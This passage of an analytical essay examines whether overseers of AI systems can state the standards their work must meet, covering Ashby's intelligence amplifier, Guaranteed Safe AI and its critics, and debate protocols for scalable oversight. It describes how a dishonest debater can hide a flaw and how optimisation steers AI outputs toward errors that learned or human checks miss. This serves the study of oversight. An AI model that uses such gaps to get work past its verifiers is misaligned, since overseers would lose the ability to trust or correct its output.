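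The other feature is that the device must produce some outcome, unless the request is so improbable that the device breaks down first. An overseer who checks proposed work can refuse all of it. The rule "Accept only plans in which a firefighter leads her out by a route that isn't burning" would wrongly reject many good rescues, but it excludes the explosion without mentioning it. So a standard that is too strict can be much shorter than a complete one. This one still isn't perfectly safe, because it doesn't require the firefighter to survive.

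The essay also doesn't establish who has to supply a long standard. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky writes that his point is the complexity of what an AI system would have to value, and that he never claimed a superintelligent system would be unable to predict or understand human values. He says that if a genie shared all your criteria, you could wish for it to do what you should wish for. The criteria still have to exist somewhere, but the genie already has them, so you can make a short wish without writing them out.

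### Whether the overseer can state the standard

A different problem arises if the overseer doesn't know what good work would look like. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't get the client to see that this is impossible. Alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and Wentworth, who works on it, thinks people who hand it to AI systems would be in the client's position. A more capable or more honest expert wouldn't solve the problem, because the client still wouldn't know what to ask for.

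In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. Researchers inspect the model's internal workings and correctly find that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question, not trying to deceive anyone. Their boss concludes that the answer can be trusted, although the researchers haven't checked whether it is true. Nobody notices the mistake, so nobody corrects it, and Wentworth concludes that trial and error can't fix mistakes of this kind.

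In the comments, Jonathan Paulson objected that the argument "proves way too much", because people successfully outsource intellectual work all the time. Nobody, including Tim Cook, could design an iPhone alone. Wentworth replied that in most successful cases the buyer could have done the work, only wanted to keep up appearances, or was buying a standardised product whose quality other experts could judge. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. He also said that his uncle, who runs a septic business, had paid for a customer-tracking app that turned out to be a mess. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that people can tell software is slow and buggy without knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle couldn't identify a competent developer beforehand and probably didn't know how much better the app could have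 been.

A commenter called DirectedEvolution offered a better way to sort the cases, by whether the buyer had a usable test. A buyer can have one without being able to do the work. The Apollo 11 mission was very hard to engineer, but anyone could see whether the astronauts landed on the moon and came back. Louis XV had the money to reward whoever made a smallpox vaccine, but nobody in his time had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. DirectedEvolution agreed with Wentworth that alignment research has no usable test at present.

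All of this evidence is anecdotal, and the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Wentworth observed that complexity theory, the source of the formal version of "checking is easier", assumes that somebody has already specified the problem correctly. Fischer mostly agreed, but replied that the difficulty then lies in specifying this particular problem, rather than in a general rule that specifying is as hard as solving. In a later review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy defended the principle that checking is easier. She argued that if it were mostly false, somebody who solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than somebody with a wrong solution. She still thought that a reckless AI company could end up like the client in the sketch.

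*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that people can use AI safely even when a full specification would be impossibly expensive, as long as they can verify the results. But this specification describes how to do the task or how the system works, not what makes a result acceptable. One of the paper's examples of "shaky" verification shows why people still need a standard for accepting results. Chemists produced thalidomide before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. A description of how to make the drug would not have helped, because people lacked a test for those effects.

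If Wentworth is right, his argument also counts against the last step. An overseer who doesn't know what good work looks like can't supply the missing standard, even if that is their responsibility. Doctors, rather than patients, write the standards of medicine, and they know more about what will make patients well. Wentworth advises the people in charge to learn more about alignment. That would help, but it addresses where expertise is needed now and doesn't show that the overseer is the only possible source of the standard.

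### Information and authority

The remaining claim is that the overseer's role is special because of authority rather than knowledge. Suppose the bank's upper limit is size 5, and an AI system correctly predicts that the board would raise it to size 6 if asked. The prediction contains all the information needed to write the new rule, but the limit is still 5 until the board votes. Li and colleagues likewise distinguish clarifying an existing intention, which supplies information, from setting or revising a goal, which takes authority that comes from an institution's rules. For tasks such as choosing research agendas or policy goals, they would have AI systems analyse and advise while the principal decides.

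This is a normative claim, and Proposition 1 doesn't support it. Missing information doesn't show that a particular person ought to decide, and a complete record wouldn't remove that person's right to decide. Li and colleagues limit their claim to AI systems that serve human purposes, and define the principal as whoever has the authority to set the goal. It follows almost immediately that people or institutions must authorise the goal, but the definitions don't explain why they should.

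Li and colleagues also mention a legal case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline didn't allow this and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected the argument. The ruling shows that an institution can be answerable for a standard it didn't write, which supports human responsibility but not human authorship.

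Political philosophy offers better support, though not all of it favours the overseer. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) distinguishes whether a decision is justified from whether its makers had the authority to make it. On that view, a machine could write an excellent standard and still have no right to impose it. But *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) discusses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account, on which a directive has authority over people, roughly, if following it helps them act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgment would. A sufficiently good machine might pass that test. Raz adds that the matter must not be one where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A defender of the overseer could rely on this condition, but would have to show for which standards deciding for oneself is more important.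 These plausibly include a society's policy goals, but not the definition of a sorted list.

One could also defend this view by arguing that authority requires moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) raises this possibility but leaves it open. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) puts more weight on whether the public can identify who made a rule, hear the reasons for it and have it reconsidered. An overseer may be able to answer for a standard without understanding it, but must understand it to explain the reasons for it.

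None of them shows that whoever runs an AI system is the right person to set its goals. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) asks on what basis AI companies should consider themselves democratically authorised to build the most powerful systems at all. Li and colleagues say their framework can't be used to judge whether a principal's standard is legitimate, and they leave that to society.

Authorising a standard can also take far less variety than composing one. A legislature can pass a long statute, drafted by others, with a yes-or-no vote, and an overseer might do the same with a standard that a machine drafted. Li and colleagues say a signature is not enough, because whoever signs needs adequate evidence, time and the power to intervene. They also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. So even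 if only the overseer can authorise the standard, the work involved depends on how much of it the overseer has to understand before approving it.

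## The view that a short rule can govern a great variety of work

If overseers have to understand a standard before approving it, a short one makes that easier. As with the sorting rule, one sentence can sometimes settle a huge number of cases. Ashby thought people can often say briefly what they want and leave a machine to do the rest of the selecting. Some people who work on AI safety defend a weaker version of this view. They accept that good work may be hard to define, but think a much shorter rule can exclude catastrophic work.

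### Selection in two stages

*Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) asked whether people could build a machine that solves problems too hard for people. Ashby mostly had social and economic problems in mind, because he thought people had built a civilisation they no longer understood. Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200, so he saw little point in looking for a cleverer leader, which would be like the Romans breeding stronger slaves when they needed a steam engine.

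Ashby began by observing that answers are easy to produce. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, identifying the equation among all strings of that length takes about 73 binary digits. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce this sequence more than 100,000 times a second, if each turn to the left or right counts as a binary digit. But they produce wrong equations just as readily. A mathematician is more useful than the air because he or she can pick the right one. So a machine that solves problems needs both a source of possibilities and something that selects from them.

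Ashby argued that a machine can do more than its designer, because the designer can use a small selection to choose the thing that does the main selecting. He was answering the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. A gardener, for example, chooses a sieve, and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. In another example, Ashby needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection, and his secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection.

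The directory makes the larger selection possible. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby says that under the law of requisite variety, nobody can magnify a selection directly, but they can supplement it from another source, which here is the directory. All the extra bits it supplies go towards carrying out Ashby's choice, because it lists Green's number but can't help him decide whether Green is the better plumber.

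The same is true of Ashby's example of twenty men who have to keep two thousand rooms at the right temperature and humidity. They can't adjust all the controls by hand, but they may be able to maintain two thousand air-conditioners. Ashby explains that each room supplies its own air-conditioner with the current temperature, so this information doesn't have to pass through the men. But a thermometer doesn't measure what temperature the people in the room would like.

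Ashby also calculates the saving for a water-bath that needs 100 one-bit corrections a day for a year, or 36,500 bits in all. If a thermostat takes 1,000 bits to design, its designer gets about 36 times as much selection as they put in. The sorting rule can do much better, because putting 1,000 different numbers in order takes about 8,500 bits of selection (one arrangement out of 1000!), and the 576-bit sentence is enough to check any number of such lists.

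A rule for single pieces of work doesn't always settle whether the whole collection is acceptable. Ashby writes that what counts as good over the long run "must be defined anew". One success in three is a good result for someone buying lottery tickets, but a bad one for someone tried for murder three times. A bank might check that every loan is below its limit and still end up with a thousand loans to the same shipping company, so it would need another rule for the total lent to one borrower.

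### A machine that searches until a condition holds

Ashby's intelligence amplifier has a source of random changes and a selector, which the designer connects to the system that needs changing, such as an economy. The selector can come to rest only when it receives a signal that the designer's condition holds. It lets random changes through to the economy until then, and blocks them afterward.

Ashby proves that if the whole arrangement ever settles, it settles in a state that meets the condition, because in any other state the selector is still changing. He had already built a small machine of this kind, called the Homeostat, which has to keep four needles near the centre. When a bystander disturbs the settings, the machine tries other combinations from a random collection of about 300,000 until the needles are stable again. Ashby didn't know in advance which combinations would work.

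The proof doesn't show that the machine will settle soon, or at all. For a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, trying every combination would take far longer than the age of the universe. But if the machine can find the right value for each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, or little more than a day at one trial a second. Either way, the machine does the searching, and the designer only has to supply the condition and build the machine.

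The condition can't come from the search, because it determines when the search stops. *Intelligence Amplification*, Krippendorff's dictionary entry on Ashby's idea, makes this part of the definition. One system generates alternatives, and another selects among them using an "externally specified criterion". The designer doesn't need to know all the alternatives, but the intelligence that the machine amplifies comes from the choice of criterion and the construction of the machine.

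Learning doesn't change this. According to the introduction to a later reprint, Ashby's earlier paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952) argued that a machine can eventually show more design than its designer put in, as long as it can use information from its own experience. The true designer is then both the person who built the machine and the environment it learned from. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) reported that draughts programs could already beat the people who had programmed them. The programs reviewed earlier games and adjusted the weight they gave to factors such as captured pieces to fit the games that ended in a win. They learned what tends to lead to a win, but the rules of draughts defined what a win was.

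### Why this works for chess, sorting and proofs

Checkmate can be defined in one sentence: the king is under attack, and no legal move ends the attack. Defining a legal move takes a few more pages at most. Ashby estimated that looking two moves ahead for both players means considering about 6^40 possibilities, or more than 10^31, and the same definition of checkmate applies to all of them.

The statement of a theorem does the same for proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it, and the proof is much longer than the statement. But the statement and the rules of logic provide a standard for any proposed proof, including proofs that use mathematics invented after Fermat's time.

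These cases are easy partly because people can write out every definition they need, and partly because the work has few other effects. A chess move changes the position on the board and little else. Sorting a list doesn't change the price of bread, so a sorting rule doesn't have to mention it.

Even here, the overseer may want more than the rule requires. A correct proof may be too obscure to teach anyone anything, and a sorting program might take a week to return the right answer. These failures are usually tolerable, and the overseer can add a time limit in a few words.

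### A society within three limits

Ashby thought that many social problems were similar. "What is wanted is often simple enough in aim," he wrote. As an example, he asked for an organisation of society that would be stable under these conditions:

- fewer than 100,000 people unemployed
- fewer than 10 crimes of violence a week
- a minimum income of more than £500 a year for each family

Suppose the designer has a statistical yearbook with 1,000 figures. The designer picks three, chooses one of ten round numbers as the limit for each, and states whether the figure must be above or below that limit. This request takes about 40 bits to state, and the machine then has to find a suitable society among an enormous number of possibilities.

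Unfortunately, a country with no people meets all three conditions. It has no unemployment, no violent crime and no family with an income below £500, and it is also very stable.

A fourth condition, that the population must be at least 50 million, would exclude the empty country. The machine might then find a society in which everyone without a job has to dig ditches at gunpoint, soldiers lock all families in their homes at night, and each family gets £501 a year in a currency that has lost nearly all its value. The designer could forbid forced labour, curfews and inflation, which makes seven conditions. The next society might put sedatives in the drinking water. Another might appear to meet the conditions only because the police have stopped recording assaults. The selector can't distinguish that society from one that does meet them, since it receives only a signal about the society.

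There is no general answer to how many conditions would be enough, but a simple model shows what the number depends on. Suppose people care about 100 features of a society, each condition covers one feature, and the machine picks a society at random from those that meet all the conditions. Each feature that the conditions don't cover has a 90 per cent chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. With three conditions, the chance that all 100 features are acceptable is 0.9^97, or about one in 27,000. With ninety, it is only 35 per cent. If a single bad feature is enough to ruin the society, the designer has to cover nearly all of them.

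At the same rate as before, a hundred conditions from the yearbook take less than 1,500 bits, less than three times the length of the sorting rule. So if everything people cared about were already a figure in a yearbook, a fairly short rule would work for a whole society. But the yearbook has no figure for whether people live in fear or can speak their minds, and somebody would have to define these things before a machine could measure them. The designer also has to think of every condition in advance, including ones few people would think of, such as a ban on putting sedatives in the water.

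The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because the features of real societies don't vary independently. Existing countries with little violence and high minimum incomes probably do well in many other respects. If the machine only had to choose among modest reforms drafted by civil servants, Ashby's three conditions might be enough to avoid anything terrible. But his design calls for a random source of "inexhaustible variety", which would produce societies where the usual correlations don't hold.

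Wiener gave more realistic examples. The owner of an automatic bottle factory who programs it for maximum productivity may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. His rule might have worked well for the first month. A machine that learns strategy from war games might win on points and sacrifice the country, if the rules of the game don't match what the country wants. Wiener was most concerned about machines that people can't interrupt in time. He wrote that people had better be sure that such a machine's purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

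### Excluding disasters instead of defining good work

Ashby mentions that regulation sometimes becomes possible if people lower their standards. He calls this a "somewhat trivial solution", but it is roughly the approach in the weaker version of the view. The overseer stops trying to specify good work and only tries to exclude catastrophic work. The verifier can then accept mediocre work and reject some good work, as long as it never accepts catastrophic work.

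As the rule about the firefighter showed, a standard that allows these mistakes can be much shorter than a complete one. If there are 1,024 possible outputs and any set of them might be the safe ones, the complete rule takes 1,024 bits. If the overseer needs only one safe output, naming it takes 10 bits. If the overseer wants 100 safe outputs accepted, and at least that many exist, naming them one by one takes 1,000 bits. No method can do it in much less than 100 bits. Only one in 2^100 of the possible safe sets contains all of any given list of 100 outputs, so the overseer needs about 2^100 lists to choose from, and specifying one of those takes about 100 bits. The length of the rule therefore depends on how many safe outputs the overseer wants it to accept.

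A short rule can also let people leave a disagreement unsettled. Suppose the bank's directors agree that loans up to size 3 can't ruin the bank, but have argued for years about sizes 4 to 8. The rule "accept nothing above size 3" is safe whichever director is right. The bank loses some business, but the directors can use the AI system without settling the argument first.

This rule is a list of permitted work. A safety rule can also be a list of forbidden work, such as "never lend to a company that is already bankrupt", which permits everything it doesn't mention. A list of forbidden work is more convenient, but it may have to grow whenever an AI system becomes able to do damage in a new way. If everything on a list of permitted work is safe no matter who produces it, that list needs to grow only when the overseer wants new kinds of work done.

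### Guaranteed Safe AI

A verifier can check a loan's size by reading a number, but to tell whether a plan for a power station is dangerous, it needs some way of predicting what the plan will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of methods for this problem. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The world model describes how the system's environment behaves, and the specification sets out what must not happen there. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

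Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir, and the specification requires the water to stay below 10 metres. According to the world model, the water rises by at most half a metre an hour, the gates take two hours to open, and open gates let water out faster than any rain can bring it in. The verifier proves that the control program starts opening the gates whenever the water reaches 8 metres. The water may therefore reach 9 metres but never 10, whatever the pattern of rain, as long as the model's assumptions hold.

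Dalrymple and colleagues allow a weaker guarantee, an upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification. The reservoir's operators might accept a proof that the chance of the water reaching 10 metres is less than one in a million a year. The definition also allows several specifications at once, so the bank could check a loan against each director's preferred limit and accept it only if it meets them all.

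The world model only has to cover the effects that are relevant to the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where possible, for example by assuming heavier rain than anyone has recorded. The reservoir's specification is short because the model contains most of the detail. Somebody has to supply that detail too, but it consists of facts about rain and gates that engineers can measure, such as how fast a gate opens, rather than the overseer's wishes.

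But the overseer's wishes do determine which effects are relevant. If the specification covers only the water level, the model can leave out the town downstream. A controller could then keep the gates open all year, emptying the reservoir and flooding the town, and still have a valid guarantee. To rule this out, the overseer would have to add a maximum flow below the dam and a minimum water level. The same difficulty arises in Ashby's society, though a reservoir has far fewer features that people care about.

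### Objections to the guarantees

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification won't provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His most general objection is that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that bugs wouldn't make the software fail, but not that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software, which leaves about 80 per cent that verification doesn't address.

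Much of the rest of his case is about how much detail a world model would need. For example, he thinks that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the virus in a complete human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulations also need data to start from. Google scientists who mapped one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology and compares what the proposals demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

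If Dickson is right about this, even a perfect specification would provide no guarantee about new viruses. His example of misinformation is more relevant to the length of the standard. A genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody presents it out of context, and it is unclear whether a rule against misinformation should reject it. A better simulation might predict who will see the photograph and what they will conclude, but it wouldn't settle whether the photograph counts as misinformation.

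A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he had replaced the actual proposals with much more ambitious ones. The commenter quoted some of the proponents' examples: DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time. A synthesiser that can't make certain known viruses needs a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to compare them with an order, but not a simulation of the human body.

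Such a list can be long, since a single viral genome of 200,000 letters, each one of four bases, takes 400,000 bits to write down. But biologists have already sequenced many viruses, so the overseer can copy most of the list instead of composing it. This reply works well for known pathogens but doesn't help with the new viruses that worry Dickson, because a list of forbidden sequences can't include a virus that nobody has thought of. A synthesiser limited to approved sequences would be safe against new viruses too, but researchers couldn't use it to make a new vaccine until somebody had approved the sequence.

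Dickson also says that advocates mostly expect proofs that would reduce the failure rate to zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the approach, because the specification can refer to the probability of a harmful outcome. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* supports the reply. But a bound on the probability of harm depends on the world model just as a proof does, so Dickson's objection about the physical world still applies. For the reservoir, a bound of one in a million is of very little use if the gates can jam and the model omits that possibility.

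Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a longer defence, credits Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds with the two most substantive critiques. It drew further objections, including a comment that planning to monitor a system while it runs would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That doesn't follow, because the guarantee assumes that the world model is right, and monitoring can show that it isn't. If a gauge shows the water rising by a metre an hour, the reservoir's operators know that the proof no longer protects them, and they may still have time to act.

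The same critic called it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. The criticism is too strong as a general claim, since the lander's engineers did specify and verify useful properties of its software. Another commenter thought enough of the plan could be salvaged to be useful, especially for software security. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. Software suits the method well because a program is already a system of symbols, so the verifier can work with the program itself instead of an approximate model, though somebody still has to state what the program should do.

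By early 2025, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs the Safeguarded AI programme, was funding projects that supporters expected to show whether the approach works in practice.

The hardest case for the weaker version of the view is an AI system that could exploit human psychology. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would write a specification that forbids this, or build a model of human psychology that errs only on the side of caution. Nobody has a description of manipulation comparable to a virus's genome. A short rule could still avoid the problem by limiting what the system can output, for instance to formal proofs that a program checks and nobody reads. The commenter anticipated this answer and asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left if people used such systems only for tasks they can formally verify. The bank's directors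 face a small version of the same choice when they stop at size 3, but they can work out how much business they are giving up.

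## The view that the overseer can judge cases instead of writing a rule

People who can't define manipulation may still recognise it in a particular message. Some researchers therefore hope that an overseer won't need a written standard if they can recognise good work in small enough pieces. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the aim as reducing harder problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". People apply the intended standard themselves, giving a verdict whenever verification requires one.

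### Two systems argue and a person decides

The best-developed version of this idea is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system won. Because only one can win, each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge's written instructions can be as short as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

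"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example about where to go on holiday, in which Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only had to see that a passport matters once Alice had mentioned it, rather than list in advance everything that matters about a holiday. This would help with Ashby's three limits on a society, where the designer had to think of every condition in advance. In a debate about the society with sedatives in its water, the opponent would have a good reason to mention the sedatives.

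Debate can also narrow a large dispute to a single step. Suppose Alice mistakes 91 for a prime and says there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total, and claims 15 primes up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob points to the second claim, which is wrong, and Alice has to split that one too. After six splits she is left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge only has to add some small numbers and check that 91 is 7 × 13. For a billion numbers, 30 splits would be enough.

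Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind by replacing the human with a fast program, H, that returns one bit. For any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that computers can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time, some H leads perfect debaters to the right answer. But they choose H to suit the problem. For the primes, H contains the definition of a prime. If the judge counted 1 as a prime, as some mathematicians once did, the debate would run just as smoothly, but 26 would win and 25 would lose.

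With human judges, the method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say it is an empirical question whether this is true in any particular setting.

### What the later theorems assume about people

In the 2018 theorem, both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves similar results in which the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself. The paper represents human judgement as an "oracle", a black box that answers any question put to it. The task is a plan with many steps, some of which consult the oracle.

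In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan says to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. People act as the oracle, judging whether a study has a clear flaw. One system carries out the whole plan and writes down every step, and a second system points to a step it considers wrong. The verifier checks only that step. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest side always wins, and the number of questions for people stays fixed however long the plan is.

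"Correct" here means whatever the plan would produce if people answered every question in it. Suppose five of nine studies find that caffeine helps, and the plan is to follow the majority of the unflawed studies. If the raters find no flaws, the correct answer is yes, by five to four. If they consider small samples a flaw and this rules out two of the five, the correct answer is no, by four to three. The theorem holds for both groups of raters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say of laws and contracts that "correctness is defined by human judgement", and this is also true of correctness in their theorem.

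A second theorem allows people's answers to vary. The first system now estimates the probability, say three quarters, that a person would call the study flawed. If the other system objects, the verifier asks many raters, and the first system wins if about three quarters of them call the study flawed. The theorem also requires that if the chance of a "yes" to each question shifts by up to one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by less than K points. The number of human answers needed grows with K².

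This can be a demanding condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if every clause is acceptable. If the probability that raters approve each clause drops from 100 per cent to 99, the chance that they approve all of them drops to about 0.004 per cent. K is then about 1,000 and K² is about a million, so it would be less work to have people read every clause. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. That number is probably far larger than necessary, since this kind of proof doesn't have to find the smallest number that works, and the version of the proof that they checked by computer uses different constants.

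Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. But calling an answer wrong requires a standard other than the oracle.

### When neither side can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake so well that neither side can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, so he can't say which of Alice's claims is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

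*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job to estimating the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice then has to pick one claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. If there are 100 claims and neither side can tell which one is false, Bob can give each a 99 per cent chance of being true. Alice will almost certainly pick a true claim, for which Bob is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. In the last round, the payoff depends on the difference between Bob's probability and a person's answer.

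Their theorem again defines the right answer by what people would say. It also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every question that comes up, and that her argument is *stable*, meaning it doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If an honest Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even if her conclusion is true. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false, and three of its authors later corrected it.

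*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee so that it holds for every question instead of on average. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob either shows that the result is too sensitive to mistakes in them or chooses one to pursue. Suppose Alice's claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and she says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support therefore do not support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

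In a debate with five such rounds, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024 (4^5). About 3,070 debates, each ending with one human judgement, are enough to catch it with 95 per cent probability. That is a lot of judgements for one piece of work, but far fewer than the 9.5 billion or so claims there would be to check if every claim were split into 99 others five times. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, as all earlier theoretical work on debate did.

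### The part of the standard that somebody still writes

Each of these protocols needs more than judgements. In doubly-efficient debate, the researcher writes the plan. In the protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues, all parties agree at the start on a rule for combining the smaller claims, such as "believe what most published papers support", and somebody has to decide that this is a good rule.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge may need to read very little of a debate even when the standard, fixed beforehand, is large. In the paper, the standard is a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. One debater states what every gate outputs, and the other points to a mistake. If the circuit has about a million gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to find the gate and three to check it. But everyone has to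 know the circuit before the debate starts, and writing it out takes about 40 million bits, because each gate has two inputs and each input takes 20 bits to identify.

Judging the pieces separately can also hide what is wrong with the whole. If 60 of the 99 papers rely on the same faulty survey, a judge who looks at one paper at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, even though the agreement among those 60 is little more evidence than a single paper would be. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post about AI systems doing alignment research, says that existing protocols, including debate, have no good solution to this problem of correlated evidence.

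The written part of the standard can be very short. In another version of doubly-efficient debate, the AI system writes the plan and justifies it, and the researcher's instructions are only to check that every step "is clearly correct" and then carry it out. Like "harm" and "prudent", this phrase gets its meaning from outside the instructions, so almost the whole standard depends on what the raters consider clearly correct.

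### Learning the standard from judgements

Since people can't judge every debate, Irving and colleagues suggest training a second system to predict the judge's decisions. The verifier then uses a predicate that nobody wrote, because it was learned from those decisions. This leaves the question of how many decisions the system needs to learn it.

A yes-or-no judgement gives at most one bit of information, so singling out one of 2^100 predicates takes at least 100 judgements. An overseer can come close to this minimum when each question rules out half of the remaining candidates. Suppose loans can come in 1,024 sizes, and a bank's directors have an upper limit in mind but have never stated it. A program can find the limit with 11 judgements by always asking about the middle of the remaining range.

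If the examples come up at random, most of them rule out far fewer candidates. A standard result in learning theory gives a number of examples that is always enough:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here H is the set of candidate predicates, not the judge, and |H| is its size. ε is the share of wrong verdicts the overseer can tolerate, and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. A predicate that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m of agreeing with all m judgements, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such predicate in H agrees with all m judgements is therefore less than |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

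With 2^100 candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is (69.3 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 7,230 examples. With at least 95 per cent probability, any candidate that agrees with all those judgements gives the wrong verdict on at most one case in 100. If singling out a predicate takes 1,000 bits instead of 100, the bound rises to about 69,600 examples, roughly in proportion to the number of bits.

The bound assumes that the intended predicate is among the candidates, and somebody has to supply the information that narrows them down. With 1,024 possible outputs and no restriction, there are 2^1024 predicates, and judging 1,023 of the outputs reveals nothing about the last one. Anyone who starts with only 2^100 candidates has already used 924 bits of information to rule out the rest. In practice, this information comes from the learning system's design and its earlier learning. If it rules out the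 predicate the overseer wants, more judgements can't restore that predicate.

### When the work stops resembling the sample

The guarantee is also an average over cases like those in the sample, so it can be true and still give little protection when an AI system searches for work that the verifier will accept. Suppose that one in every 10,000 candidate plans is good, and that the learned predicate accepts it along with 99 bad ones. The predicate is wrong on less than 1 per cent of plans, so the guarantee holds. But a system that generates plans at random and submits the first one that passes will submit a bad plan 99 times out of 100.

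A trained system can do even worse, because it learns which kinds of plan tend to pass and produces more of them. If some plans become up to w times as common as they were in the sample, the bound on the error rises from ε to wε. With ε = 0.01, the bound reaches 1 when w is 100, and it then guarantees nothing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect with human reviewers, where optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

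The same problem affects the judge in a debate. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post about UK AISI's work on debate, considers the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions. It warns that the questions at the end of a debate may be very different from the ones people normally answer, so someone who is right about 99 per cent of ordinary questions could be wrong about nearly all the questions that trained debaters raise.

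The post suggests letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions, so that Alice wins only if her argument survives a few wrong answers. A commenter asked how anyone could know what share to allow, since many of these questions have no known right answers to check people's answers against. One reply was that teams of experts with more time can sometimes give better answers, which reveals part of the error. Another was to raise the share until it starts to prevent useful work, then lower it a little, though this does not show how often people are wrong.

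### Whether the burden has only been spread out

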